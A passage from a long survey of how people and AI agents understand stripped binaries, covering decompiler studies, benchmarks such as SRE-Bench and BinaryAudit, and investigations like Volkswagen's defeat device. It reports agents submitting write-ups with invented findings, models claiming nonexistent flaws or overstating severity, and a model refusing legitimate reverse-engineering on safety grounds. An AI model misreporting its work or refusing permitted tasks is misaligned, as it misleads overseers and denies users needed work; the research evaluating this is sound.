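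The people who built DREAM++ also ran the experiment, although they hid the names of the tools. Nine of the 17 professionals who began the experiment finished it. The Hex-Rays version dates from 2015, so the scores are a poor guide to the current version's performance.

Later surveys by a different team gave less clear results. Enders, Behner and colleagues, in *dewolf* (2023), rebuilt the DREAM++ method in a new decompiler called dewolf and collected 135 complete responses to three online surveys in 2020 and 2021. In the first survey, they used the same naming style for every decompiler's output and found no serious differences in comprehension between their tool, Ghidra and Hex-Rays. However, the body of the test function was only three lines long in the source, which left little structure to improve.

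By the third survey, the researchers had improved the dewolf decompiler considerably, and 83% of respondents ranked its output first for one function, ahead of Hex-Rays and Ghidra. The researchers had written that function to include features that decompilers handle badly, and respondents stated a preference rather than solving a task. In some examples, most respondents also preferred code whose structure differed from the assembly, as long as it behaved the same and was easier to read.

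### Names supplied by a machine

*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the names and types that DIRTY predicts for Hex-Rays output help people reading it.

The 40 participants were 30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person, all with some experience of reverse engineering. Everyone read four functions of at most 50 lines each, taken from open-source projects. For each function, participants saw at random either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with DIRTY's names and types. They then answered two questions about it, such as what value a variable would have at a certain line or what a group of lines was for. They were not allowed to use the internet.

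DIRTY made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or speed. After adjusting for question difficulty and participant ability, Yang and colleagues estimated that its users took 26 seconds longer per question, with a standard error of 17 seconds. The 95% range runs from about 7 seconds faster to about a minute slower, so DIRTY is unlikely to save much time on average. The accuracy estimate is much less precise. Its 95% range runs from 40% lower odds of a correct answer with DIRTY to 45% higher odds, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit or a real harm.

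These averages also hide large differences between functions. The clearest harm came from `postorder`, which visits every item in a tree-shaped collection of data and calls a function on each one. It takes three arguments: the tree, the function to call, and some extra data to pass along. The researchers told participants this and asked them to match each argument to its role. The important line looked like this in the two versions:

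```c
v5  = a2(a3, a1);     /* plain Hex-Rays */
ret = (e)(cmp, t);    /* with DIRTY's names */
```

A function call in C has the function before the opening bracket and the values it receives inside the brackets. So in the plain version, `a2` is the function, `a3` is the extra data and `a1` is the tree. Hex-Rays had also given `a2` the correct kind of type, a pointer to a function.

DIRTY correctly predicted that one argument was a tree and that another was a function, but it labeled the wrong argument as the function. It named the extra data `cmp`, short for "compare", and gave it a type that belongs to comparison functions. It named the real function `e` and gave it a type that means only "a pointer to something". DIRTY thus replaced correct information from Hex-Rays with a plausible mistake.

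Almost everyone who saw the plain version answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names got it wrong. Those who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each variable. One wrote that they had "ignored the types and looked at the use". Those who answered incorrectly had relied on the labels, and one called the names "very intuitive". Across all four functions, people who gave wrong answers tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful than people who gave right ones.

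In another function, DIRTY named a variable `ret`, the name programmers normally use for the value a function returns, but the function never returned that variable. People who used DIRTY took about three and a half minutes longer to answer one question about that function correctly. The suggestions seem to have helped with the other two functions. In one that joins two file paths, participants who had DIRTY's names answered more accurately, possibly because the tool had correctly labelled one argument as text.

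Participants' opinions did not reliably match these effects. They clearly preferred DIRTY's names to those from Hex-Rays, although the names had not improved their results. On the fourth function, participants who had DIRTY's output did better than the others but often complained that its types had hindered them.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether names closer to the originals led to better answers. On several measures of similarity, closer names were associated with slower work, and on some, with less accurate answers. The study used only four functions, each with its own similarity score, so this pattern may reflect which functions were hard rather than an effect of the names. Still, the result does not support the common assumption in decompiler research that a tool with a higher similarity score will be more useful to people.

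No group in the experiment read the original source or names chosen by a person. DIRTY also dates from 2021, and a current language model would probably make fewer mistakes like the one in `postorder`. But people might then check its suggestions less often, so the harm might not fall in proportion to the mistakes.

### Analysts working with a language model

Basque, Doria and colleagues, in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), studied people who could question a language model while they worked. They began with a survey of 153 people who had used such models for reverse engineering. About a third used them often or always, and another third sometimes. A quarter found the models highly useful, 68% occasionally useful and 7% unhelpful. Respondents liked the models' summaries and name suggestions, but complained of wrong or misleading answers, especially about code that was large, deliberately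 scrambled or highly mathematical. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts, so the figures may not represent the profession.

Forty-eight of these people then took part in an experiment. Half described themselves as novices and half as experts. The researchers wrote two programs of 26 functions each, a server that carries out remote commands and a manager for encrypted files. Each program contained flaws that would let an intruder read a protected file, and participants had to explain how. They read the code in IDA Pro, which shows both assembly and decompiled code, but could not run the programs. For one program, chosen at random, they also had a language model that could summarise functions, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions.

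The researchers recorded 109 hours of work and 1,517 uses of the models. Two of the researchers marked each written explanation out of 8, with points for facts such as which encryption method the program used. They divided each mark by the minutes taken to get a comprehension rate.

With a language model, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate hardly changed. The rate depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who scores 4 points in 40 minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores all 8 in 100 minutes, though an overseer would normally want the second person's report.

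The experts' average also combined gains on some functions with losses on others. On four functions that implemented standard methods, such as a common way of encoding data as text, experts with a model were more than twice as fast as those without. On two functions that the researchers had designed for the programs, experts with a model took over three times as long as those without. Of the names that the models gave the standard functions, 85% matched the originals in meaning, compared with 66% of the names that people chose. For the other functions, the figures were 57% and 65%, which is not a significant difference. Code written for a single program is often what an auditor most needs to understand, because nobody else has documented it.

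With a model, experts ended up with an average of 84 names, types and comments, compared with 54 without one. Novices ended up with 67, compared with 41. But only the items people had added themselves correlated with higher scores for understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces an analyst to commit to an idea of what a function does, and that a ready-made name lets the analyst skip this step. The correlation could also arise because people who already understand a function find it easier to name. One of the most successful habits was to read the model's summary of a function and then choose a name for it oneself.

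The most harmful model outputs were reports of security flaws that did not exist. Three participants wrongly wrote that the server had a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets data run past the end of the memory reserved for it) because a model had suggested one. Each had spent at least three times as long as average on the function where the flaw was supposed to be. Participants who more often asked the models to find vulnerabilities also tended to get lower marks, though those who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask.

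Models did not increase the number of people who misunderstood the programs. Twenty of the 96 explanations contained a mistake about what the program did, half from people with a model and half from people without. However, only people with a model described flaws that did not exist at all.

How people used the models mattered more than how often. The ten participants with the highest comprehension rates asked an average of 1.7 questions per function, compared with 3.4 for the lowest ten. Nine of the top ten usually asked all their questions on their first visit to a function and then worked without the model. One expert said that relying on the model had sometimes "caused me to miss important details".

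The available models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the newer ones might help experts more and report fewer nonexistent flaws. The programs were also small and not deliberately scrambled, and real analysts can usually test a suspicion by running the program.

### When names help and when they hurt

Most of these results make sense if readers treat a name as a hypothesis about the code. A good name suggests the right hypothesis, which readers only have to confirm, and this is how developers could understand `indexOfAny` in a few minutes. Without names, readers have to work out an explanation from the operations, which takes longer but doesn't start them with a mistaken idea. A bad name suggests the wrong hypothesis, and some readers stop checking too soon. The developers who misread `replaceChars` made this mistake with human-written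 names, and the participants who misread `postorder` made it with machine-generated ones.

A tool that supplies a mixture of good and bad names will help with some functions and hinder with others. This would explain why Yang and colleagues found almost no average benefit from DIRTY's names, although Ceccato and colleagues found that removing real names did serious harm. DREAM++'s naming is less risky. Its name for a downloaded file's address comes from a call in the binary, whereas DIRTY's `cmp` was only a likely name for an argument in that kind of function.

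Clearer structure carries less risk of this kind, as long as the decompiler preserves the program's behaviour. A reader who sees `i % 2 == 0` instead of a confusing set of addresses has less to work out and doesn't have to check a new claim about the code's purpose. The DREAM++ experiment is good evidence that clearer structure helps with complicated functions, while the first dewolf survey suggests that it makes little difference to simple ones.

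An overseer should therefore check a tool's guessed names against how the code uses each variable, especially for the few variables that control money, access or secrets. The bad names in these experiments were all accidental, and a dishonest programmer could choose more convincing ones.

These experiments don't measure how much better an auditor would do with the source. The closest to a direct comparison is the work by Qin and colleagues on Java, which gave readers no problems to solve. For a stripped C program, the difference is probably larger than the experiments on names alone suggest, because the reader also loses comments and many types. On the other hand, most of these experiments gave people short pieces of code they could not run, while a working analyst can search the whole binary and watch it execute.

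## Tests of AI systems reading source, decompiled code and binaries

The analysts in the experiment by Basque and colleagues could question a language model, but they did the investigating themselves. Newer models can work as agents, choosing and running tools on their own until they have an answer. An overseer who can't read pseudocode could give a binary to such an agent and read its report. How well this makes up for missing source code depends partly on whether AI readers also need the names, comments and types that compilation removes.

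### Agents and people on the same two programs

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the two programs from that experiment, the remote-command server and the encrypted-file manager. The models worked in IDA Pro through an interface with 61 tools and, like the human analysts, could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts at each program and wrote up its findings. GPT-5.1 marked every write-up on seven points of understanding. In a sample of 200 marks, 94.5% matched the consensus of three human markers.

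For comparison, the researchers took the ten people who had earned the most points per minute on each program. These are some of the average scores out of 7:

| Reader | Server | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| 28 people in the middle | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
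| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Doria and colleagues could statistically rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 score more than one point below the best people. These models took about 11 minutes per program, while the best people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager. But both programs are small, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it.

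The three strongest models also worked differently from people. Typically, only 8% of their visits to functions in the server were return visits, compared with 86% for the best people. The models never used the tools for renaming functions or adding comments, which people used often. A human analyst leaves a file full of names and notes that the next person can check, but an agent leaves only a write-up and a log of its tool calls.

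### What source code adds for an AI reader

Doria and colleagues then compared decompiled code with source code while keeping everything else the same, which the experiments with people did not do. When an agent asked for a decompiled function, the altered interface returned the original source code instead. Across the nine models, the average score rose by 0.80 points on the server and 0.58 on the file manager.

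For the three models classed as frontier (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the gains were 1.07 and 0.20 points, neither statistically significant. With five runs per model, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The two stronger models also had little room to improve on the server, where they already scored more than 6.5 out of 7.

Source code more clearly reduced how much the strongest models read. With pseudocode, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 opened an average of 89% of the server's functions and 73% of the file manager's. With source code they opened 65% and 33%, and understood the programs about as well. Good names presumably showed them which functions they could skip. Skipping functions saves time when the programmer is honest, but a dishonest programmer could put a back door in a function called `format_date` and hope the agent skips it.

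In another experiment, the researchers took the tools away and put the whole program into the prompt. Compared with using the tools, having all of IDA's pseudocode at once raised the average score by 2.09 points on the server and 0.84 on the file manager. Having all the disassembly changed it by +0.51 and −0.51, and neither change was significant. (For the frontier models alone, the paper's text and its table disagree about whether disassembly made a significant difference on the server.)

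The agents that received source code still had to navigate it with the tools, which weaker models often did badly, so the larger gain from pseudocode doesn't mean that pseudocode is better than source code. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 to 6.8 on the server once it had all the pseudocode. That could help an overseer who isn't allowed to send a confidential binary to an AI company.

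This method works only if the program fits into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries to see how many would fit into a window of a million tokens (fragments of words). The pseudocode was too long to fit for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications. Disassembly takes up about twice as much space as pseudocode, so a decompiler helps an AI reader partly by shortening the text.

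### Larger programs, with and without symbols

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a test built from larger programs that no model can have seen. Experts took over 5,000 hours to write 19 private programs, which average about 17,000 lines. The researchers compiled them in various ways and protected some against analysis, producing 262 binaries. Each binary comes with six automatically graded tasks, 1,572 in total. In one group of tasks, the agent has to write a program that can communicate with a server in an undocumented protocol. In another, it has to clean up after harmless imitation malware without damaging the user's files.

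Keeping the programs private made them much slower and more expensive to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 10 minutes and $2 for a file compressor that the researchers had made by changing some 200 lines of a public one, but about 95 minutes and $31 for their own full-size compressor. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that models could answer some public reverse-engineering puzzles from the descriptions, without the binary. Scores on well-known programs are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a supplier's private code.

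These are some of the SRE-Bench results for models with their public safeguards on:

| Model | Binaries with all six tasks solved | Average tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 3.69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 1.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 1.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.21 |

The percentages exclude runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused the task on safety grounds, so its percentage covers only 181 of the 262 binaries. An overseer with a legitimate reason to examine a program could meet the same refusals.

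Spence and colleagues also compared different builds of the same programs. When the symbols were stripped, the four weakest models lost 50% to 71% of their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 10% to 15%, and GPT-6 Astra lost essentially nothing. Compiler optimisation barely affected these four stronger models, but it lowered the weaker models' scores by 17% to 41%.

Human analysts usually find optimised code much harder. The stronger models seem able to work through it, but most models depend on names to find the parts that matter. In an extreme case during the test's development, an early build still contained the name of a hidden feature as readable text, and an agent found the feature by searching for text without analysing any code. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks.

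GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with the proof that a binary can lack all evidence of its author's purpose, because every SRE-Bench task concerns behaviour, which the binary contains in full. None requires working out what the programmer meant by a field, so a model could get a perfect score and still have to guess whether "offset 4" in the bank's record stands for staff.

SRE-Bench also does not measure how much source code would help, because no agent received any. Spence and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 do well on security tests with source code, but those tests use different programs and tasks.

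Deliberate protection, such as encrypting the code until it runs and detecting when someone is watching, was a much bigger obstacle than optimisation. On otherwise identical builds, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks solved to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but its cost per solved task rose by half. A supplier who wants to keep an overseer out can therefore still defeat most agents.

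### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Spence and colleagues also tested some models without safeguards or spending limits and gave them four attempts at each binary. GPT-6 Astra solved all six tasks in 88.0% of its attempts and solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 82.1% and 98.1%.

The higher figures depend on a grader that already has the right answers. GPT-6 Astra failed to produce a complete solution in 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and for 69 binaries it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An overseer who ran the model four times on each binary would therefore get both good and bad answers for about a quarter of them. The researchers did not test whether the model, or a person, could tell which answers were good.

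More computation sometimes helps. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of the binaries per attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. Benkraouda and colleagues found much less benefit when they tested nine models on 88 public puzzles. In failed runs, the models usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what the code did, and few of these runs succeeded with extra budget or reasoning effort. The two tests used different models and programs, so an overseer can't assume that a longer run will succeed where a shorter one failed.

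### Finding a planted back door

Auditors often don't know whether there is anything to find, which makes their task vaguer than those in SRE-Bench. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a test for which the researchers added back doors to four open-source network programs and stripped the binaries. An agent usually had to say whether a binary contained a back door and, if so, give the address of the function. The researchers did not try hard to hide the back doors and thought a skilled analyst would find them fairly easily.

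In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. Taken together, the models falsely reported a back door or similar problem in 28% of their runs on clean binaries.

One of Claude Opus 4.6's failures involved dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses. The added code took text from an incoming network message and ran it as a command. The model found the right function and recognized that it ran a command, but mistook it for dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It moved on without checking where the command came from.

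As in the bank example, the model gave the innocent explanation because it is the usual one. The binary contained the evidence against that explanation, a few steps earlier in the data flow.

Grabowski and colleagues describe a case in which a function name that survived compilation helped Claude Opus 4.5 find a back door in a web server. The model noticed that part of the server could run commands and traced this to a function called `li_check_debug_header`. It treated the combination of that name and a command as a classic sign of a back door, then confirmed it by reading the code. A more careful intruder would have avoided giving this clue by choosing a less suspicious name.

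Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error on a clean program. It reported that a setting for how long to keep stored data was a way to run commands, and described the steps in detail. In the source code, the program only reads the setting as a number. The researchers could dismiss the report quickly because they had the source, but an overseer with only the binary would have had to trace each step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview now leads Quesma's leaderboard, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, also at 49%, with false alarms on 17% of clean binaries. A version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and raised no false alarms. The leaderboard lists no model newer than GPT-5.4, so it omits the models that did best on SRE-Bench.

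In Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview* (2026), the model found the back doors in dnsmasq in 21 of 24 runs, but it failed all nine runs of the three tasks that involved broken authentication in Dropbear, a program for remote logins. A weakened login check is harder to spot than code that runs commands, which has to call on the operating system and so gives a reader something to search for. The weakened check may be only a changed comparison, which looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the rule it should enforce.

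The false alarm rate matters even more when back doors are rare. Suppose one binary in a thousand has one. Among 100,000 binaries, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rates would find 49 of the 100 back doors and raise about 17,000 false alarms, or roughly 350 for each back door found. Grabowski and colleagues consider a false alarm rate below 0.001% necessary for practical use. A test with 24 runs on clean binaries can't show that a model's rate is anywhere near that low, even if the model raises no false alarms.

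### Verdicts with a trail of evidence

Microsoft's Project Ire is an agent that decides whether a file is malicious. It uses decompilers, including Ghidra, and other tools, and starts without any information about where the file came from. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gave results from two tests:

| | Windows drivers from public collections | Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify |
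|---|---|---|
| Malicious files that it caught (recall) | 83% | 26% |
| Flagged files that were malicious (precision) | 98% | 89% |
| Harmless files that it flagged | 2% | 4% |

Analysts can largely rely on the agent when it flags a file, but not when it clears one. The figures imply that about half of the harder files it did not flag were malicious.

The agent also keeps what Microsoft calls a "chain of evidence", a log of the findings that led to its verdict. A separate tool checks the claims in the final report against this log and against statements by human experts. In one report on a program that disables antivirus software, the agent described a function as a defence against debugging. The checking tool marked this as unsupported, and the published report states that the idea could not be fully validated. The verdict rested on the better-supported claim that the program shuts down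 antivirus software.

Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a later case, in which the malware contained the name of a known group of attackers in plain text. The agent described what the code did, function by function, but declined to say who was responsible, which was sensible because anyone can put a name in a file.

An audit trail can also show that the agent was right in a dispute. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that the agent had several times contradicted a human expert and been right.

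### Rebuilding source code before looking for flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had the model reconstruct source code from stripped binaries of commercial software, to restore some of what the compiler had removed. They then gave it both the reconstruction and the binary, and told it to look for vulnerabilities but to "validate against the original binary where appropriate". They ran this search many times on each program.

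Carlini and colleagues used the method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave them full control of smartphones. The manufacturers had not fixed any of these flaws by April 2026, so the researchers withheld the details, and outsiders could not judge how accurate the reconstructed source was. The researchers call it only "plausible". A model's rewrite can lose the flaw an auditor is looking for, so the instruction to go back to the binary is essential.

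Memory errors are much easier to confirm than logic flaws, because existing tools can detect when a running program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues could therefore separate real memory errors from false reports almost perfectly in open-source programs. They had no such test for logic flaws, where the program runs normally but fails to enforce a rule that it should.

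They report that the model can still distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. Their example is a login function, which should admit only authorised users. That rule is the same everywhere, so a model can apply it to a binary once it has recognised the function. Someone would have to tell the model about a rule specific to one company, such as locking accounts after three failed attempts.

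### Checking an AI system's explanation

An agent may have made up any of the names and purposes in its report on a binary. *AsmRAG* (2026) audited 2,148 claims by a malware detector of the same name, which explains assembly code in words. The evidence fully supported 97.1% of the claims about details such as constants and loops, 90.8% of those about structure and 81.6% of those about the code's role in an attack, so claims about the code's role deserve the most suspicion.

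The researchers also checked 120 explanations against the programs' source code. Of 527 references to a named algorithm or a particular constant, 11 (2.1%) had no basis in the source. Typically the model had given a custom routine the name of a standard one, such as CRC-32, a common checksum. An overseer without the source could catch that error by calculating the real CRC-32 for some data and comparing it with the routine's output.

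Other claims need other kinds of evidence. Suppose that an agent has examined the bank's withdrawal check, which a decompiler shows as `sub_1180`:

| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence that the report can include | How an overseer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The function at address 0x1180 approves any withdrawal if the value at offset 4 is not zero | The address and a small test program | Run the function on an empty account, with 0 at offset 4 and then with 1 |
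| Only the personnel import sets this value | The address of every instruction found that writes to it | Inspect those instructions, and watch the value while the program runs |
| The value marks members of staff | Nearby messages and the source of the imported data | Compare the marked accounts with the payroll |
| The program has no back door | A list of the functions examined and the tests run | Look for important functions that are missing from the list |

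The first claim is the easiest to settle. Someone who knows little assembly could do it by running the agent's test, if a colleague confirmed that the test calls the real function. The second is harder, because the search and the observation could both miss a write through a calculated address. No test of the program can settle the third, because it concerns what the bank intended.

A log of tool calls lets an overseer see whether the agent looked at the code. In about 70% of the runs that scored zero in the experiment by Doria and colleagues, the agents made no more than two useful tool calls but still submitted full write-ups with invented findings. All of these runs came from open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and none from the frontier models.

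Running an agent again can expose an unstable answer, as with the 69 binaries on which GPT-6 Astra both succeeded and failed. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did when it missed the changes in Dropbear all nine times. A second model that starts from the first one's report is not an independent check. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026), which describes a search for flaws in source code, warns that the report may bias an AI judge. In its method, a coding agent writes an attack, runs it in isolation where possible and records whether it reaches the suspect code. The final report must list any condition that remains unconfirmed.

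People who can judge such evidence are still valuable. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies that tried these models in spring 2026 got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and validated the findings. One of the companies, XBOW, found Mythos extremely powerful for auditing source code but weaker at confirming that an attack would work, and said the model sometimes overstated how much a flaw mattered in practice.

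An agent's report is hardest to check when the agent finds nothing, because the overseer has no address to look up and no attack to run. The overseer can still test the agent by planting a back door in a copy of the binary, as Grabowski and colleagues did, and seeing whether the agent finds it. If the agent misses it, the clean report on the original is weak evidence that the original has no back door, but even a success shows only that the agent can find back doors of that kind in that program.

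## Investigations that had only the binary

Human analysts were reading binaries long before AI agents could, and some have exposed functions that a manufacturer wanted to hide. These investigators had no source code, but they usually had evidence beyond the machine code. Studies of analysts at work help explain how such investigations succeed.

### How analysts find their way around

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, asked 16 experienced analysts to pick an interesting program they had recently examined and repeat the work while sharing their screens. Most of the programs were malware, firmware or ordinary software that might have security flaws. The original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

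The analysts generally began with an overview. Fifteen listed the program's text strings and its calls to outside libraries, and seven ran the program to see what it did. One of them saw a message about the limits of the free version, then searched the code for that text because he expected the licence check to be nearby.

Next they scanned the most promising functions for familiar clues. Once they had a specific question, most answered it by experiment. Thirteen ran the program under conditions they had chosen, usually in a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that someone can inspect its memory. The answers raised new questions, and the analysts went back to scanning. These are some of the clues they used:

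| Clue | Analysts who used it (of 16) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to libraries and the operating system | 15 | One call in a piece of malware was a common way of hiding other calls |
| Text strings | 15 | A list of well-known websites suggested a check for an internet connection |
| Patterns of loops and branches | 13 | A router compared one value with several constants, probably to identify its own model |
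| Constants | 11 | Values from 0 to 51 suggested a pack of cards |
| Variable names | 11 | The name `hold`, in the same program, suggested poker |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 | The opening instructions of a function showed which registers held its arguments |

Apart from variable names, these clues normally survive compilation. They let analysts skip most of the code, and Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone read more than 50 lines one by one. The analysts also tested their guesses. One thought some malware used Blowfish, a standard encryption method, so he downloaded a public version and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched. Ten analysts consulted technical documentation, and seven searched the web for unusual constants, because some algorithms always use the same ones.

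*RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of a program analysts skip. Its 72 participants had to find the input that would make each of two small stripped programs print "Success!!". They worked on a website that showed only assembly and blurred all but one block of instructions at a time, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

The two programs had 155 blocks, of which 94 mattered to the answer. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped 6. Experts dismissed 22% of the blocks after a single look of less than two seconds, compared with 7% for novices. The experts took 92 minutes on average and the novices 340. Part of that gap comes from the definition of an expert, because the researchers had classed people as experts only if they finished within 172 minutes.

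Most people in both groups started at the program's main function and followed its calls to other functions. A minority, more of them experts than novices, found the success message first and worked backwards from it. Neither order was clearly faster. Only novices went through the functions one after another regardless of what each function did. Few experts surveyed the whole program before concentrating on part of it, perhaps because the programs were small.

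Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) report in *Decomperson* on Decompetition, a contest they ran. Players could not skip any part of the program, because the gowas perfect decompilation, which means writing source code that compiles to the original machine code. They typically outlined the whole program first, with a placeholder for each function, and then worked on one function at a time. Those who achieved a perfect match had spent about 70% of their time getting their program to pass all the behavioural tests, and the rest getting the compiler to produce the same instructions.

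Renaming is a routine part of this work. In the interviews by Votipka and colleagues, 14 of the 16 analysts renamed variables and 14 took notes. One explained that a call to `40F880` meant nothing to him, but that once he had renamed the function "read file" he could understand every later call to it. Mantovani and colleagues recorded an average of 19 variable renames and 12 function renames for experts, and 7 and 2 for novices, although the differences were not statistically significant. Burk and colleagues found that players usually changed variable names late, when they had a better idea of what the variables were for. (The contest binaries still contained function names, so players did not have to invent those.)

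The researchers counted renames but didn't time them, so the figures don't show how many hours the original names would save an auditor. Much of the work in renaming something probably goes into finding out what it does, and typing the new name takes only a moment.

### Volkswagen's "acoustic condition"

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests. Its diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. According to Scientific American, the company had confessed when the EPA and California's regulator refused to certify its 2016 models until it explained its skewed emissions readings. When Contag, Li and colleagues analysed the software for *How They Did It* (2017), they therefore knew from the start that they were looking for code that could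 recognise a test.

Such code is possible because the tests are standardised. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The American city test, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. A car's engine controller can compare the duration and distance of a drive with these figures.

Bosch made the controllers and wrote their software, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting constants. Addresses on embedded chips mean little without documentation, and Contag and colleagues found theirs on websites where car enthusiasts trade files for tuning engines. They used two kinds of document:

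- Function sheets are Bosch's diagrams of how each part of the software works, with the names of its variables and constants. One set runs to 8,771 pages.
- A2L files link the addresses in a particular version of the firmware to names, units and short descriptions. In one of these files, the byte at `0xC0000CDD` has the name `InjCrv_stNsCharCor` and a German description that means "status of the acoustic condition".

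Since the documents came from unofficial sources, the researchers checked important parts of them against the machine code, and they matched.

The diagram showed that the "acoustic condition" was used for something other than engine noise, despite its name. When the engine starts, the controller sets the value to 1 if temperatures and air pressure are within broad limits, then tracks time and distance. The firmware contains pairs of curves, each giving the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at every moment of a particular journey. Once the car's distance falls outside every pair, the controller changes the value to 0. For instance, a car that covers 60 kilometres of motorway in half an hour can't be taking the FTP-75 test.

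Contag and colleagues plotted the curves beside the published test schedules and found that several matched closely. A value of 1 therefore meant that the car might be being tested, and 0 meant that it was on the road.

The controller used different engine settings in the two cases, including how much exhaust gas it recirculated into the engine. Recirculating more gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. The function sheets listed the parts of the software that used the acoustic condition, so the name helped the researchers trace the condition's effects, even though it was misleading.

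The researchers could also read newer code for which they had no function sheet. In firmware for the Passat from December 2014, some curve checks now also depended on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. They reconstructed the rule from the machine code. If the driver held the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second, the controller ruled out those tests. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions when this version appeared.

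Contag and colleagues then wrote a tool, CurveDiff, to find the same logic in other firmware without using A2L files. It disassembles the firmware and locates the standard function for reading a value from a curve. It then looks for pairs of calls that use the same time but different curves, and whose results are the upper and lower limits for one distance. Finally, it compares those curves with the published tests.

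The researchers collected 963 firmware images (complete copies of a controller's software), and CurveDiff successfully analysed 924 of them, typically in under two minutes each. It flagged 406, or 44%. Of these, 333 had at least one working pair of curves. The other 73 contained the logic, but all their curves were disabled by constants in the firmware. The researchers also used the tool to confirm that the acoustic condition changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images.

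CurveDiff finds only devices that work like Volkswagen's. The researchers had to examine the firmware of the Fiat 500X by hand, after a German environmental group accused the car of exceeding emission limits. They found no test curves, but they found a timer that let the software use an additional set of rules for cleaning the nitrogen oxide trap in the exhaust system during the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started. After that, the software cleaned the trap less often, which saves fuel but increases emissions.

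A reader with only the binary could have thought the timer was innocent, such as part of the engine's warm-up. The function sheet made an innocent explanation much harder to believe, because it labelled one set of rules "homologation", which means official approval for sale, and the other "real driving". A week before the accusation, Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published.

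The documents also helped Contag and colleagues work out who was responsible, which they could not have learned from the machine code alone. They found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that the carmakers had enabled them.

### Trains that stopped after repairs

Impuls trains made by the Polish company Newag began failing after servicing as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). As the shortage of working trains grew worse, an employee searched online for Polish hackers and found Dragon Sector, a group that takes part in security competitions. (One member later helped to build BinaryAudit.)

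Gizmodo reports that the group had only a week to get the trains running before the operator sent them back to Newag for more expensive servicing. The full analysis took two months according to Ars Technica, or several months according to Kaspersky's *Hacking a train*.

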